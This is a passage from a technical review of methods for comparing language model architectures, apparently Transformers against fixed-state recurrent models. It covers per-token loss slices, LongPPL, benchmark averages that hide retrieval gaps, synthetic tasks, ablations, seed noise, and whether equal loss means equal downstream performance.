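The definition of a recall token comes from *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which compared Transformers with gated convolutions, an earlier family of efficient architectures that mix tokens through learned filters. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the validation text, a mixed collection called the Pile, but accounted for 82% of the average gap in perplexity. (A slice's share of the gap is its term in the sum above divided by the whole sum.) Among models of about 350 million parameters, RWKV was 0.65 nats worse than attention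 on recall tokens and 0.01 nats better on the rest, so recall tokens explained its entire deficit. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a gated convolution model twenty times its size.

In the 2026 comparison, recall tokens account for only about a fifth of Gated DeltaNet's small overall deficit, and Kimi Delta Attention has no overall deficit. Both the gap on recall tokens and their share of the text are smaller than in the RWKV comparison. That share depends on the text and the tokenizer. With the same tokenizer, Lindqvist and Orvieto counted 3.8% recall tokens in a subset of the Pile but 1.7% in their own educational web text. The choice of validation text can change which architecture has the lower loss. If the gaps on recall tokens and on other tokens stayed the same, Kimi Delta Attention and softmax attention would tie on a text in which one token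 in seven was a recall token, and softmax attention would have the lower loss on more repetitive text.

Two models can also have the same average loss because larger differences between them cancel. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) examined three 1-billion-parameter models from the development of Olmo Hybrid: a Transformer, a hybrid, and a recurrent model with Gated DeltaNet layers but no attention. Late in training, the Transformer and the recurrent model had roughly the same loss over all tokens. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher. Its lower loss on nouns, verbs and similar words that did not complete a repeated sequence offset this difference.

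The loss gap between the 7-billion-parameter models Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 also varies by token. In prose, Olmo Hybrid's loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words and by 0.024 nats on function words such as "the" and "of". The gap shrank almost to zero on long repeated sequences.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant context

A repeated word pair is a crude sign that a prediction depends on earlier text. A model may be able to guess the second half of the pair anyway, and it may need distant context for a word that completes no pair at all. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, identify the relevant tokens by an experiment instead. A separate evaluator model predicts every token twice, once with the full text before it and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens. A token x_i is a key token if

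ln p_0(x_i | full context) − ln p_0(x_i | short context) > 2

and ln p_0(x_i | full context) > −2

where p_0 is the evaluator's probability. The first condition requires distant context to make the token at least 7.4 times more probable. The second requires the evaluator to give the token a probability above 13.5% with the full context, which removes tokens that stay hard to predict regardless. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the key tokens alone:

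LongPPL = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ ln p(x_i | full context) ], with the sum over the n key tokens

Fang and colleagues calculated this for nine models on long government reports and compared the results with scores on three benchmarks of long-context ability. The correlations were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 (negative because lower perplexity is better), compared with −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 for ordinary perplexity. Perplexity on repeated word sequences correlated only slightly better than ordinary perplexity, at −0.41, −0.10 and −0.05, which suggests that recall tokens capture only part of long-context ability.

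With only nine models, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.11 is wide, from about −0.72 to 0.60. The models also use different tokenizers, which distorts a comparison of ordinary perplexities. Comparing each model only with itself avoids this problem. In LongEval, a model has to find one number in a long list. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 100% to 48%. Its perplexity on the numbers rose from 1.49 to 2.08, while its perplexity on the rest of the answer, which repeats the wording of the question, rose only from 2.15 to 2.24.

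LongPPL's main evaluator was a Transformer, so the metric measures how well other models predict the tokens for which a Transformer benefits from distant context. A fixed-state model might use distant context for different tokens, which LongPPL would miss. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) applies LongPPL to hybrids and also uses a Transformer evaluator, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

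### Slices chosen after the fact

Anyone who chooses slices after seeing the results can always find one on which two models differ. The simplest example is the set of tokens on which model A happened to do better than model B. Model A will have the lower loss on that slice even if the two models are runs of the same recipe.

Less blatant searches have the same problem. *Context-Aware Testing* (Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2024) points out that each slice an investigator examines is implicitly a separate hypothesis test. If two models are truly equal and someone tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of slices controls this, but makes real differences harder to detect. Small slices make the problem worse because chance alone can produce large gaps in them, as *Automated Data Slicing for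 Model Validation* (2018) notes.

The remedy is to choose a few slices in advance, for a stated reason, and then test them on text that wasn't used to choose them. An open-ended search is still useful. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats automatic slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses, and checking them as a separate task.

The evidence on recall meets this standard fairly well. Lindqvist and Orvieto took their definition, including the cutoff of 1,250 occurrences, from the 2023 study and applied it to held-out text and newer architectures. They also had reason to expect the result, since a fixed-size memory cannot keep everything. They added the comparison of first and second mentions themselves, so it is weaker confirmation, though it shows larger gaps.

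Li and Merrill built one of their slices from the ten word classes that most favoured the hybrid in the 7-billion-parameter models. Restricting the comparison to this slice roughly doubled the largest gap between hybrid and Transformer in the separate 1-billion-parameter runs.

When Fang and colleagues let each model select its own key tokens for LongPPL, the nine scores all fell between 1.64 and 1.92 and no longer reflected long-context ability. This happened because each model was scored on tokens it could already predict well.

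Loss on held-out text still varies with the random seed, so a gap between architectures on a slice should also be clearly larger than the gap between two softmax runs with different seeds.

### The same answer, two prompts

A gap in the loss on recall tokens may not show up when people use a model. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this on question-answering tasks in which the document containing the answer comes before the question. One example from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, is about the singer who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*. The usual prompt is the start of a sentence that restates the question, for the model to complete. The alternative prompt is the four words directly before the answer in the document, "Goblin King (played by".

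They also replaced the answer throughout the document with random words, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". A model that answers "Syrup Check" must have taken it from the document. The table gives the accuracy on 1,190 TriviaQA questions.

| Document and prompt | Softmax | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Original document, original question | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| Original document, exact preceding words | 83.6% | 69.8% |
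| Substituted answer, original question | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Substituted answer, exact preceding words | 73.8% | 60.3% |

The difference is 1.3 points with the original question, which is within sampling error, but nearly 14 points with the exact words. The models seem tied on the original question partly because both have trouble finding the answer from a paraphrase, and partly because some answers come from memory of the training data. After the substitution, Kimi Delta Attention still gave original answers such as "David Bowie" on 14.6% of the questions, about as often as it was right with no document.

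Few users know the four words before the answer they want, so the exact-words prompt tests retrieval more than realistic use. But some ordinary tasks supply such a cue. In FDA, a document-extraction test, the prompt is often a heading that also appears in the document. With the original prompt, softmax attention scored 52.7% on FDA and Kimi Delta Attention scored 9.5%.

### Capacity and learning

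Fixed-state models could be worse at recall because their memory is too small or because training does not teach them to use it. In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) argue for the first explanation. A recurrent model needs memory proportional to N to answer questions about any of N key–value pairs, so a model with fixed memory must fail once the input is long enough. They also found that a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, despite its competitive perplexity, scored 5 points lower on recall tasks than a Transformer less than half its size.

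Putting the document and question into the prompt twice raised the scores of 16 recurrent models by 11 points on average, without retraining. When a model reads the document the second time, it has already seen the question, so it can store what the question asks for. In a comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, the repetition raised Mamba's score by 11.8 points and a Transformer's by 10.0, so the Transformer's lead over Mamba only shrank from 13.1 points to 11.3.

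Memory capacity is limited, but the limit may lie well beyond the lengths at which language models already struggle. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured it with an artificial task in which a model reads random key-value pairs and must supply the value whenever a key reappears. Small models with S numbers in memory could retrieve roughly S/32 pairs, largely regardless of their parameter count. With a larger vocabulary the figure was S/36, which implies about 3,600 pairs for one layer of their language models, whose memory holds 131,072 numbers. When trained on the task, a single DeltaNet layer of that size retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs, and a plain linear attention layer retrieved 3,018. The language models have 20 such layers, and their training texts were only 4,096 tokens long.

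Ordinary training produced much worse performance than this. When the pretrained DeltaNet model read a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by its repetition, it predicted 56% of the repeated tokens correctly, against 95.4% for softmax attention. With 4,096 tokens, its accuracy was about 50%, hardly better than if it had not read the passage before. Fine-tuning on copying raised this to 99.8% with a memory of the same size, but cut the model's accuracy on new text from 49.4% to 22.4%. The experiment therefore shows what the memory can hold in a model that has lost much of its ability to predict new text.

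A milder intervention had a smaller downside. During the last 20% of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto inserted copies of earlier sentences into the training text, so that the copies made up about 10% of it. They also reweighted the loss, adapting a method that Fang and colleagues had proposed along with LongPPL. If a token is more than e (about 2.7) times as probable given the full context as given a short one, its weight is that ratio, capped at 5. For example, a token with a probability of 0.4 given the full context and 0.1 given the short one counts four times as much as usual. Neither change alters the architecture or the number of training tokens. The table shows the results for Kimi Delta Attention, with one run per row.

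| Training | Validation loss | Document extraction | Question answering | Exact-words prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.344 | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% |
| Repeated sentences | 2.356 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% |
| Reweighted loss | 2.377 | 29.5% | 35.2% | 51.7% |
| Both | 2.398 | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% |

Of these four runs, the one with the lowest validation loss had the worst recall. Using both methods from the start of training raised extraction to 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of a softmax model with standard training.

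Other work suggests that learning is a large part of the problem. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained small fixed-state models that could recall 32 pairs but fell to chance when they had to find 4 among distracting tokens. A distance curriculum, which changes the training examples and not the model, raised accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that recurrent models succeed at recall and copying only within a narrow range of learning rates, so some earlier comparisons may have blamed the architecture for failures caused by poor tuning.

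Better training narrows the gap between the architectures but does not close it. With both interventions, all four of Lindqvist and Orvieto's fixed-state models overtook the standard softmax model on recall tokens at least 512 tokens back. But softmax attention also improved when they trained it the same way, and its lead fell from between 0.33 and 0.56 nats to between 0.22 and 0.34. The remaining lead could come from the limits of a fixed-size memory, or softmax attention may learn more about retrieval from the same examples.

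## How benchmark averages hide missing skills

A benchmark average can hide a weakness in much the same way as an average loss. If models A and B score A_i and B_i on test i of n, the gap between their averages is

mean of B − mean of A = (1/n) × Σ_i (B_i − A_i)

In a benchmark average, a model's lead on one test cancels an equal deficit on another, and a skill that none of the tests requires doesn't affect the result.

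A benchmark average can hide a large difference in a single skill, as two 8-billion-parameter models from Allen-Zhu's 64 runs show. One is a Transformer and the other is GDN2, the improved Gated DeltaNet. Both have Canon layers and were trained with the same learning rate. GDN2 averaged 67.9 on 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, slightly above the Transformer's 67.1. But when Allen-Zhu asked both models for a birth year that appeared among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the Transformer was right 98.2% of the time and GDN2 was right 68.2% of the time.

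If this retrieval test were a fourteenth benchmark, the Transformer would lead on average by 69.3 to 67.9. GDN2 leads by 0.8 points on the other tests but trails by 30 on retrieval, so the two models would tie if retrieval made up only 2.6% of the average (0.8 × (1 − w) = 30w, where w is retrieval's weight).

### Retrieving a birth year

Each example in the retrieval test contains five sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", each giving a different person and year. Allen-Zhu interleaved these sentences with Wikipedia text and ended with a question about the first person's birth year. A question about the last person would be easier, because a model could copy the nearest year without matching the name. The model writes up to ten tokens, and its answer counts as correct if it contains the right year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. Sentences like these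 are common in biographies, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain a failure.

The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The fixed-state models are Mamba2, GLA5 (the improved gated linear attention) and GDN2, each with and without Canon layers.

| Background tokens | Transformers | Fixed-state models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% or more | 99.1% or more |
| 500 | 99.5% or more | 94.9% to 98.2% |
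| 2,000 | above 97% | 68.2% at best |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | 50.2% at best |

With 500 background tokens, the lowest score among fixed-state models with 1.3 billion parameters was 72.5%, while Transformers of every size scored at least 99.5%. With 2,000 background tokens, no fixed-state model of any size scored above 73.3%.

Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so its standard error is at most 1.6 points. Allen-Zhu did not repeat the runs with other seeds, but the deficit appears in three fixed-state designs at three sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The set-up also favoured the fixed-state models. At the two smaller sizes, they trained on texts of 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the Transformers, and their learning rate was chosen from three options instead of two.

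The Transformers have their own weakness, handling more background tokens than they saw in training. With 5,000 of these tokens, the versions without Canon layers scored at most 2.6%, and the best fixed-state models beat them. The versions with Canon layers still scored between 26.7% and 70.2%.

Allen-Zhu argues that fixed-state models have high averages because the 13 benchmarks mostly reward knowledge stored in the weights. In support of this, Part 4.1 of the series found that fixed-state models with Canon layers stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than Transformers did. Nobody has measured how much of the benchmark average this advantage accounts for, but it would explain why fixed-state models can have good averages despite poor retrieval.

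Perplexity did not predict retrieval any better. At 8 billion parameters, every fixed-state model had lower perplexity on WikiText than the plain Transformer but retrieved less reliably with 500 background tokens. With Canon layers, GDN2 and the Transformer had almost the same perplexity, 9.20 and 9.19.

Existing tests that supply a passage did show part of the gap. On BabiLong, which hides short stories in irrelevant text and asks questions about them, the Transformer with Canon layers scored 55.3 and the best fixed-state model scored 44.8. On a set of question-answering and extraction tasks with shorter prompts, the Transformer led 64.8 to 62.1. These tests also require reading comprehension or reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill was missing.

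### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Some retrieval tests show no gap between architectures. In a single-needle test, the model has to find the number in one artificial sentence, such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is ...", hidden in a long text. At about 500 tokens, all 24 of Allen-Zhu's configurations trained on 1 trillion tokens scored between 99.4% and 100%. At 8,000 tokens, twice their training length, the largest Mamba2 and GDN2 models still scored 100% on one version of the test.

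This is a ceiling effect. The odd sentence stands out from its surroundings, so even a model with a small memory has a strong cue to keep it, which it would not have for an ordinary birth year. When every model passes, the test shows that they can all do the easy version, but not how they would compare on a harder one.

Allen-Zhu's two-hop test has the opposite problem. It gives three people's birth years, matches each of them with a new person born in the same year, and asks when one of the new people was born. The model has to answer at once, without writing down the intermediate step. With no background text, the problem is seven sentences, or about 100 tokens. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and every configuration except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers stayed within 5 points of that. All of them could retrieve a directly stated year at this length, so the failures must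 come from the extra step. Rewording the prompt, adding worked examples, and using the hybrids Allen-Zhu tried did not help.

The large Transformers reached about 50%, though most of this advantage disappeared with 500 background tokens. A model would score 50% if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest, or if it always ruled out one wrong year and guessed between the other two. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

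Guessing also makes small differences in skill harder to see. If a model can solve a share s of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, its expected score is

g + (1 − g) × s

If the guessing rate g is one third, a model that can solve 5% of the questions scores 36.7%, only 3.3 points more than a model that can solve none. With 1,000 questions each, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the comparison would usually fail to detect the gap. A tie near the guessing rate is therefore almost no evidence about which architecture is closer to acquiring the skill.

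A strict scoring rule can also keep scores near zero. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 architectures with 150,000 to 200,000 parameters on 16 small artificial tasks. In one task, the model reads 128 digits and must keep a running total modulo 10. Softmax attention and the linear fixed-state models scored near zero on this task and on a similar one with permutations. But an example counts as correct only if every running total is right. A model that got each total right with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, would get only 2% of the examples right (0.97^128). Two models that score near zero could therefore differ considerably in how often their individual totals are right.

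Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs did much better on the task than these models. But LSTMs struggled with recall and copying, at which attention was strong. In an average over both kinds of task, these differences would offset each other.

Tests that are too easy or too hard also shrink the gap between models' average scores. If two models tie on eight of 16 tests for this reason, a ten-point lead on the other eight becomes a five-point lead overall.

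### Tasks that isolate one skill

One way to raise scores above the floor is to train models on the skill directly. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu built five artificial tasks and trained models of under 100 million parameters on them from scratch. The training data include easier versions of each problem, so that a model can learn to follow one link before following two. The table shows how the designs compared when all had Canon layers.

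| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps | Transformers followed chains 2 to 4 times as long |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | Gated DeltaNet did best or equal best, Mamba2 worst |
| Capo | Memorise invented biographies, each seen 100 times | Fixed-state models stored about 40% more per parameter |
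| Mano | Work out nested arithmetic modulo 23 in one go | Gated linear attention was behind, the others about equal |
| Lano | Write sequences that obey an ambiguous grammar | Transformers with partial rotary encoding did best |

Every design had the same data and the same number of training steps, so a low score means that a design learned slowly. It might still have learned the skill with more training.

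Several of these findings held up in the much larger runs on web text. Canon layers helped Transformers, and gated linear attention with Canon layers matched Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2. Fixed-state models also retrieved poorly. The finding that fixed-state models learn long chains more slowly remains untested on web text, because almost every large model did no better than guessing on two-hop questions.

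This is a good record, but it comes from one researcher, who chose which findings to follow up. The Gated DeltaNet result may not strictly have been a prediction, because Allen-Zhu added those small-scale experiments in a later version of Part 4.1, and the current version already mentions preliminary results from the large runs.

*Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses another set of small tasks, called Mechanistic Architecture Design. Its working hypothesis is that scores on such tasks predict how architectures rank in large-scale language modelling, and the paper cites earlier evidence for this. But even if the scores correctly ranked architectures by overall performance, that would not show that a model uses the tested skill on ordinary text.

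A design that learns recall in a synthetic test may learn far less of it from ordinary text, because the training is very different. For its recall test, *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) trains separate models on sequences of 512 random token numbers that begin with 32 to 128 key–value pairs, and only the recalled values count towards the training loss. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's web text, recall tokens were 1.7% of the total.

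The ranking can also depend on details that full-size models don't share. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, one-layer Transformers failed the recall task at every width, while a well-tuned one-layer Mamba solved it. With two layers, the Transformers always succeeded. Since language models have dozens of layers, the one-layer ranking is a poor predictor of how they compare.

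Zuhri and colleagues warn that a model that succeeds on one version of a task may fail on another. Their benchmark therefore tests three kinds of recall: plain key-value pairs, pairs among distracting tokens, and keys and values that span several tokens. Boesch and Wee's small models, for example, recalled plain pairs but failed when distractors were added.

Failure on a synthetic task may matter less in practice than it seems to, because a model that writes out its reasoning can split a two-hop question into two one-hop questions. Allen-Zhu answers that a model able to take two hops per written step would still reason twice as far in the same number of steps.

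The birth-year test avoids some of these problems. Its examples are artificial, but its sentences are ordinary and the models learned from web text, so the test measures a skill they acquired without special training.

### Finding the component responsible

A published architecture combines several parts, so comparing two whole architectures doesn't show which part caused a difference between them, even if the difference is large and reliable.

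Boesch and Wee separated the parts in very small one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters and a memory of 1,024 numbers. One part was a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. It resembles a Canon layer, but sits only inside the recurrent part of the network. It helps with recall because a key and its value are neighbouring tokens. To store the value under the key, a layer needs information about both at the same position. The convolution brings the key's information to the value's position without enlarging the recurrent memory.

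The table gives accuracy at recalling 32 pairs, averaged over ten or twenty seeds. A model that picked a random value from the list would score about 0.07. RWKV-7 is another fixed-state design, and its erasing term, like the delta rule, removes what the memory already holds under a key.

| Design | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
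| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 without the erasing term | 0.390 | 0.958 |

With the convolution in both models, Gated DeltaNet scores 0.983 on recall and Mamba-2 scores 0.592. Without it, Gated DeltaNet scores 0.518. Mamba-2 normally includes the convolution, so comparing it with a Gated DeltaNet that lacks one would mostly measure the effect of the missing convolution. Someone who saw only that comparison might conclude that the delta rule doesn't help with recall.

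The last two rows isolate the erasing term. It raises the score by 0.26 without the convolution (0.32 in a repeat of the experiment) and by 0.034 with it, and Boesch and Wee describe its contribution as an order of magnitude smaller once the convolution is present. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 0.958 has little room to improve. But the erasing term removes a larger share of the errors when the convolution is present, cutting the error rate from 4.2% to 0.8%, compared with 61% to 35% without it.

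These figures also depend on the learning rate. When Boesch and Wee tuned it separately for each version of Gated DeltaNet, the one without the convolution rose from 0.518 to 0.870, and the convolution's advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.13. Tuning hardly helped their Mamba-2 without the convolution, which reached only 0.172. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, however, reports that its Mamba models could still recall without the convolution. The difference may come from the implementations. Boesch and Wee wrote their own version of Mamba-2, which performs worse than the official one. The official version scored 0.867 at the same learning rate and 0.955 after tuning. It trails a tuned Gated DeltaNet with the convolution, which scored 1.000, by much less than the table suggests.

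Results from larger models support the main point. In Part 4.1, removing the convolution from Mamba2 lowered its performance to that of gated linear attention without a convolution, both on the artificial tasks and in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on web text. Gated linear attention had looked like the weakest design in Allen-Zhu's first comparison, but it lacked the convolutions that Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet had. With Canon layers, it could follow chains of four links instead of one, and it matched or overtook Mamba2.

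Memory size also often differs between architectures. By default in a widely used software library, a Mamba2 block holds twice as many numbers in memory as a gated linear attention block, and a Gated DeltaNet block holds one and a half times as many. This alone could explain a difference in recall between the default versions, so Allen-Zhu gave all three the same memory size in the large runs.

### Two update rules with the same loss curve

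After Allen-Zhu matched the memory of GLA5 and GDN2 and added Canon layers, the two models had nearly the same training loss throughout, although only GDN2 uses the delta rule. This similarity doesn't show that their update rules do the same thing.

The fact that the two curves rise and fall together is weak evidence for this, because both models read the same batches and a difficult batch raises the loss of any model. The fluctuations reflect the data, so only the equal height of the curves gives information about the models. Allen-Zhu found such matching fluctuations in nearly all runs that shared a data order. In one GDN2 run, they stopped matching after about 50 billion tokens, which he took as a sign that the data order had changed when the run resumed.

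With Canon layers, exchanging one rule for the other made almost no difference to average next-token prediction loss. Without them, GDN2 had the lower loss at every size. These results fit Allen-Zhu's view that the delta rule had mainly supplied short-range mixing, but the same curves could arise if each model did better on different tokens and the differences cancelled in the average. Comparing the models' losses on separate groups of tokens would help decide between these explanations.

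The delta rule is not the only difference between the two models. GLA5 has a separate decay factor for each channel of its memory, whereas GDN2 has only one per head. The finer decay may help about as much as the delta rule, so the tie does not show that either is useless. Kimi Delta Attention combines the two, and in Lindqvist and Orvieto's smaller models it had a lower loss than either gated linear attention or Gated DeltaNet, though with only one run of each.

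The retrieval scores don't settle the question either. These are the results with 2,000 background tokens, using the best learning rate for each model:

| Parameters | GLA5 with Canon | GDN2 with Canon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 48.3% | 47.9% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 66.6% | 68.2% |

The 16.5-point gap at 3 billion parameters is about eight times its sampling error, so those two trained models differ in how well they do this task. But the gap is absent at the sizes above and below, which would be odd if the update rule caused it.

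Retrieval can vary widely between seeds. In one of Boesch and Wee's experiments, ten small models with the same design and training recipe had to find a few pairs among distractors. Five scored 1.00, and the others scored 0.92, 0.82, 0.58, 0.13 and 0.06. Comparisons based on only a few seeds can therefore be misleading. In another of their comparisons, removing the decay from Gated DeltaNet seemed to raise recall by 0.32 with three seeds, but with twenty the difference was 0.04 and no longer detectable.

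Nobody has measured the seed noise of the birth-year test in the large models. If its standard deviation were 8 points, single runs of two equally good designs would differ by at least 16.5 points about one time in seven, and at least one of three such pairs would do so 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 16.5 points would then take about four runs of each design. Detecting a true gap of 1.6 points, the difference at 8 billion parameters, would take nearly 400.

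## Whether equal loss means equal performance on later tasks

Researchers who compare architectures by loss usually want to know something else, such as how well the models will answer questions or perform after further training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explicitly state the assumption behind this practice, which is that a model's abilities depend only on its loss as long as the training text stays the same. They call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and rely on it to compare designs by the resources each needs to reach a given loss.

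The argument that equal loss means equal performance on later tasks has two premises. The first is that a lower loss means a better model of the text. This follows from the definition of the loss, because the only part a model can reduce is its divergence from the true distribution. The second is that later tasks draw on this model of the text. A quiz question followed by its answer is text, so a model that predicts text well should give the right answer a high probability. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) also builds on what the model has already learned. If both premises are true, two models with equal loss should do equally well.

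The premises support only the conclusion that lowering the loss will usually improve performance. Equal loss guarantees equal performance only if nothing else about a model affects performance, and two models can reach the same average loss by predicting different tokens well. Finding out whether models with equal loss perform equally well in practice therefore requires experiments.

### Loss-to-loss curves

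Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that equal loss means equal performance on later tasks, in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained Llama-style Transformers and Mamba models, which have a fixed-size memory, with up to about 420 million parameters. The training text was FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (a general web crawl) or the uncopyrighted part of the Pile. They added published models of up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints.

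For each checkpoint they recorded the validation loss and the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer to a question, given the question. The questions came from nine multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. As training proceeds, both losses fall, and the checkpoints of one training recipe trace out a curve:

L_task ≈ K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_task

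Here E_val and E_task are the lowest losses that any amount of training on this data could reach, and K and κ are fitted to the checkpoints. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line and K is its slope.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time, trained new models and checked whether these fell on the old curve. Changing the training text moved the curve by an average of 0.11 bits per byte (an area of 0.22 between the old and new curves, over a range of 2 bits per byte). Changing the architecture moved it by an average of only 0.01 (an area of 0.02). The tokenizer, model size, length of the training texts and optimizer settings had similarly small effects.

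They also compared individual pairs of models after about 8 billion training tokens. Each cell in this table gives the loss of a 421-million-parameter Mamba model, followed by the loss of a 417-million-parameter Llama model.

| Training text | Validation loss on the same text | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | Mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 / 2.90 | 5.27 / 5.73 | 3.01 / 3.02 | 2.14 / 2.24 | 3.88 / 4.04 |
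| The Pile | 2.75 / 2.75 | 6.07 / 5.96 | 3.23 / 3.26 | 4.51 / 4.46 | 4.70 / 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 6.34 / 6.25 | 2.94 / 2.95 | 5.04 / 5.33 | 4.75 / 4.78 |

The HellaSwag losses are almost identical, and so are two of the three means. But the FineWeb-Edu models differ by 0.46 in ARC-Easy loss despite their equal validation loss. By comparison, replacing a Mamba model with 368 million parameters with the one in the table lowered the validation loss by 0.08 and the ARC-Easy loss by only 0.15. A smaller pair trained on FineWeb-Edu differed by 0.36 in the same direction, so the gap is probably not due to chance in one run. The fitted curves average over tasks and run from early training to the end, so a difference that matters between two finished models can look negligible on them.

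Some design choices did seem to move the curve. One group of published models fell clearly off it, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is that those models use the same table of token vectors for input and output. They also cite earlier work in which adding layers to a network during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy. They trained Transformers of 4 to 134 million parameters with randomly chosen numbers of layers and attention heads, and with normalization (a rescaling of the activations) either before or after each sub-layer. When they plotted accuracy against loss on several multiple-choice tests, all the models followed the same trend. However, they tested only Transformers, and the training texts were just 1,024 tokens each.

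### The choice of validation text

Loss is always measured on a particular text, so whether two models have equal loss can depend on the text used for validation. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparisons, the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4 had losses within 0.02 of their Llama counterparts' on the text they were trained on. On the Pile, which none of these models were trained on, the Mamba models' losses were 0.08 to 0.17 higher.

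When models have different training data, the choice of validation text can change which models look better at a given loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed models that an earlier study had trained on C4 or on RedPajama, another large collection. They plotted accuracy on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, against validation loss. The RedPajama models were more accurate at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models were more accurate at a given loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups fell on the same curve when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models looked much better when it was code.

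The likely reason is that RedPajama includes a lot of program code and C4 very little. A model trained on C4 has to be good at English before it reaches the same code loss as a weaker model trained on RedPajama. When the two models have equal loss on code, the C4 model is therefore much better at English. This problem is much smaller when two architectures train on the same text, though the Pile results show that it doesn't disappear.

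The 2025 paper is better known for finding that only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) in the earlier study improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, accuracy got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. The outcome also depended on the set-up. CommonsenseQA had an irregular curve in one group's experiments and a smooth one in another's, which used a different number of answer options.

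This is a serious problem for predicting a large model's accuracy from small ones, but it is only indirectly relevant to whether models with equal loss perform equally well. If accuracy on a task first falls and then rises as the loss improves, the curve is hard to extrapolate, but two models with equal loss could still have the same accuracy. Only the results on noisy and trendless tasks suggest that models with equal loss perform differently, and some of that variation may be sampling error. Lourie, Hu and Cho note that models of different sizes tend to perform equally well when their losses are equal, and two of the three later wrote *Small-Scale Experiments*.

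### Same loss, different accuracy

In an older set of experiments, Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022) deliberately trained models to equal losses. They used artificial text generated by a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which moves between hidden states and emits a token from each) and OPT, an existing language model. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They say a model that has reached this minimum is in the saturation regime.

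Their models learned to fill in masked words rather than to predict the next one. To measure what a model had learned, Liu and colleagues mostly froze its weights and trained a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its activations. On the grammar text, for example, the probe had to identify the grammatical category at some position in the sentence's parse tree. They found three ways to change the probe's accuracy while the loss stayed almost the same:

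- Training for longer. Accuracy continued to rise after the loss had stopped falling, by 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the hidden Markov text.
- Using a larger model. This raised accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.
- Changing the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues added an adversarial objective, designed to spoil the model for later tasks without raising its loss.

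The table shows the effect of the adversarial objective on a model with 235 million parameters. The lookup table in the last row is an imaginary model whose activations are the correct probabilities for each masked word.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

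The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. Normally trained models must therefore contain something useful for these tasks that is not in their predictions, or is at least harder for a linear classifier to read from them.

### Flatness

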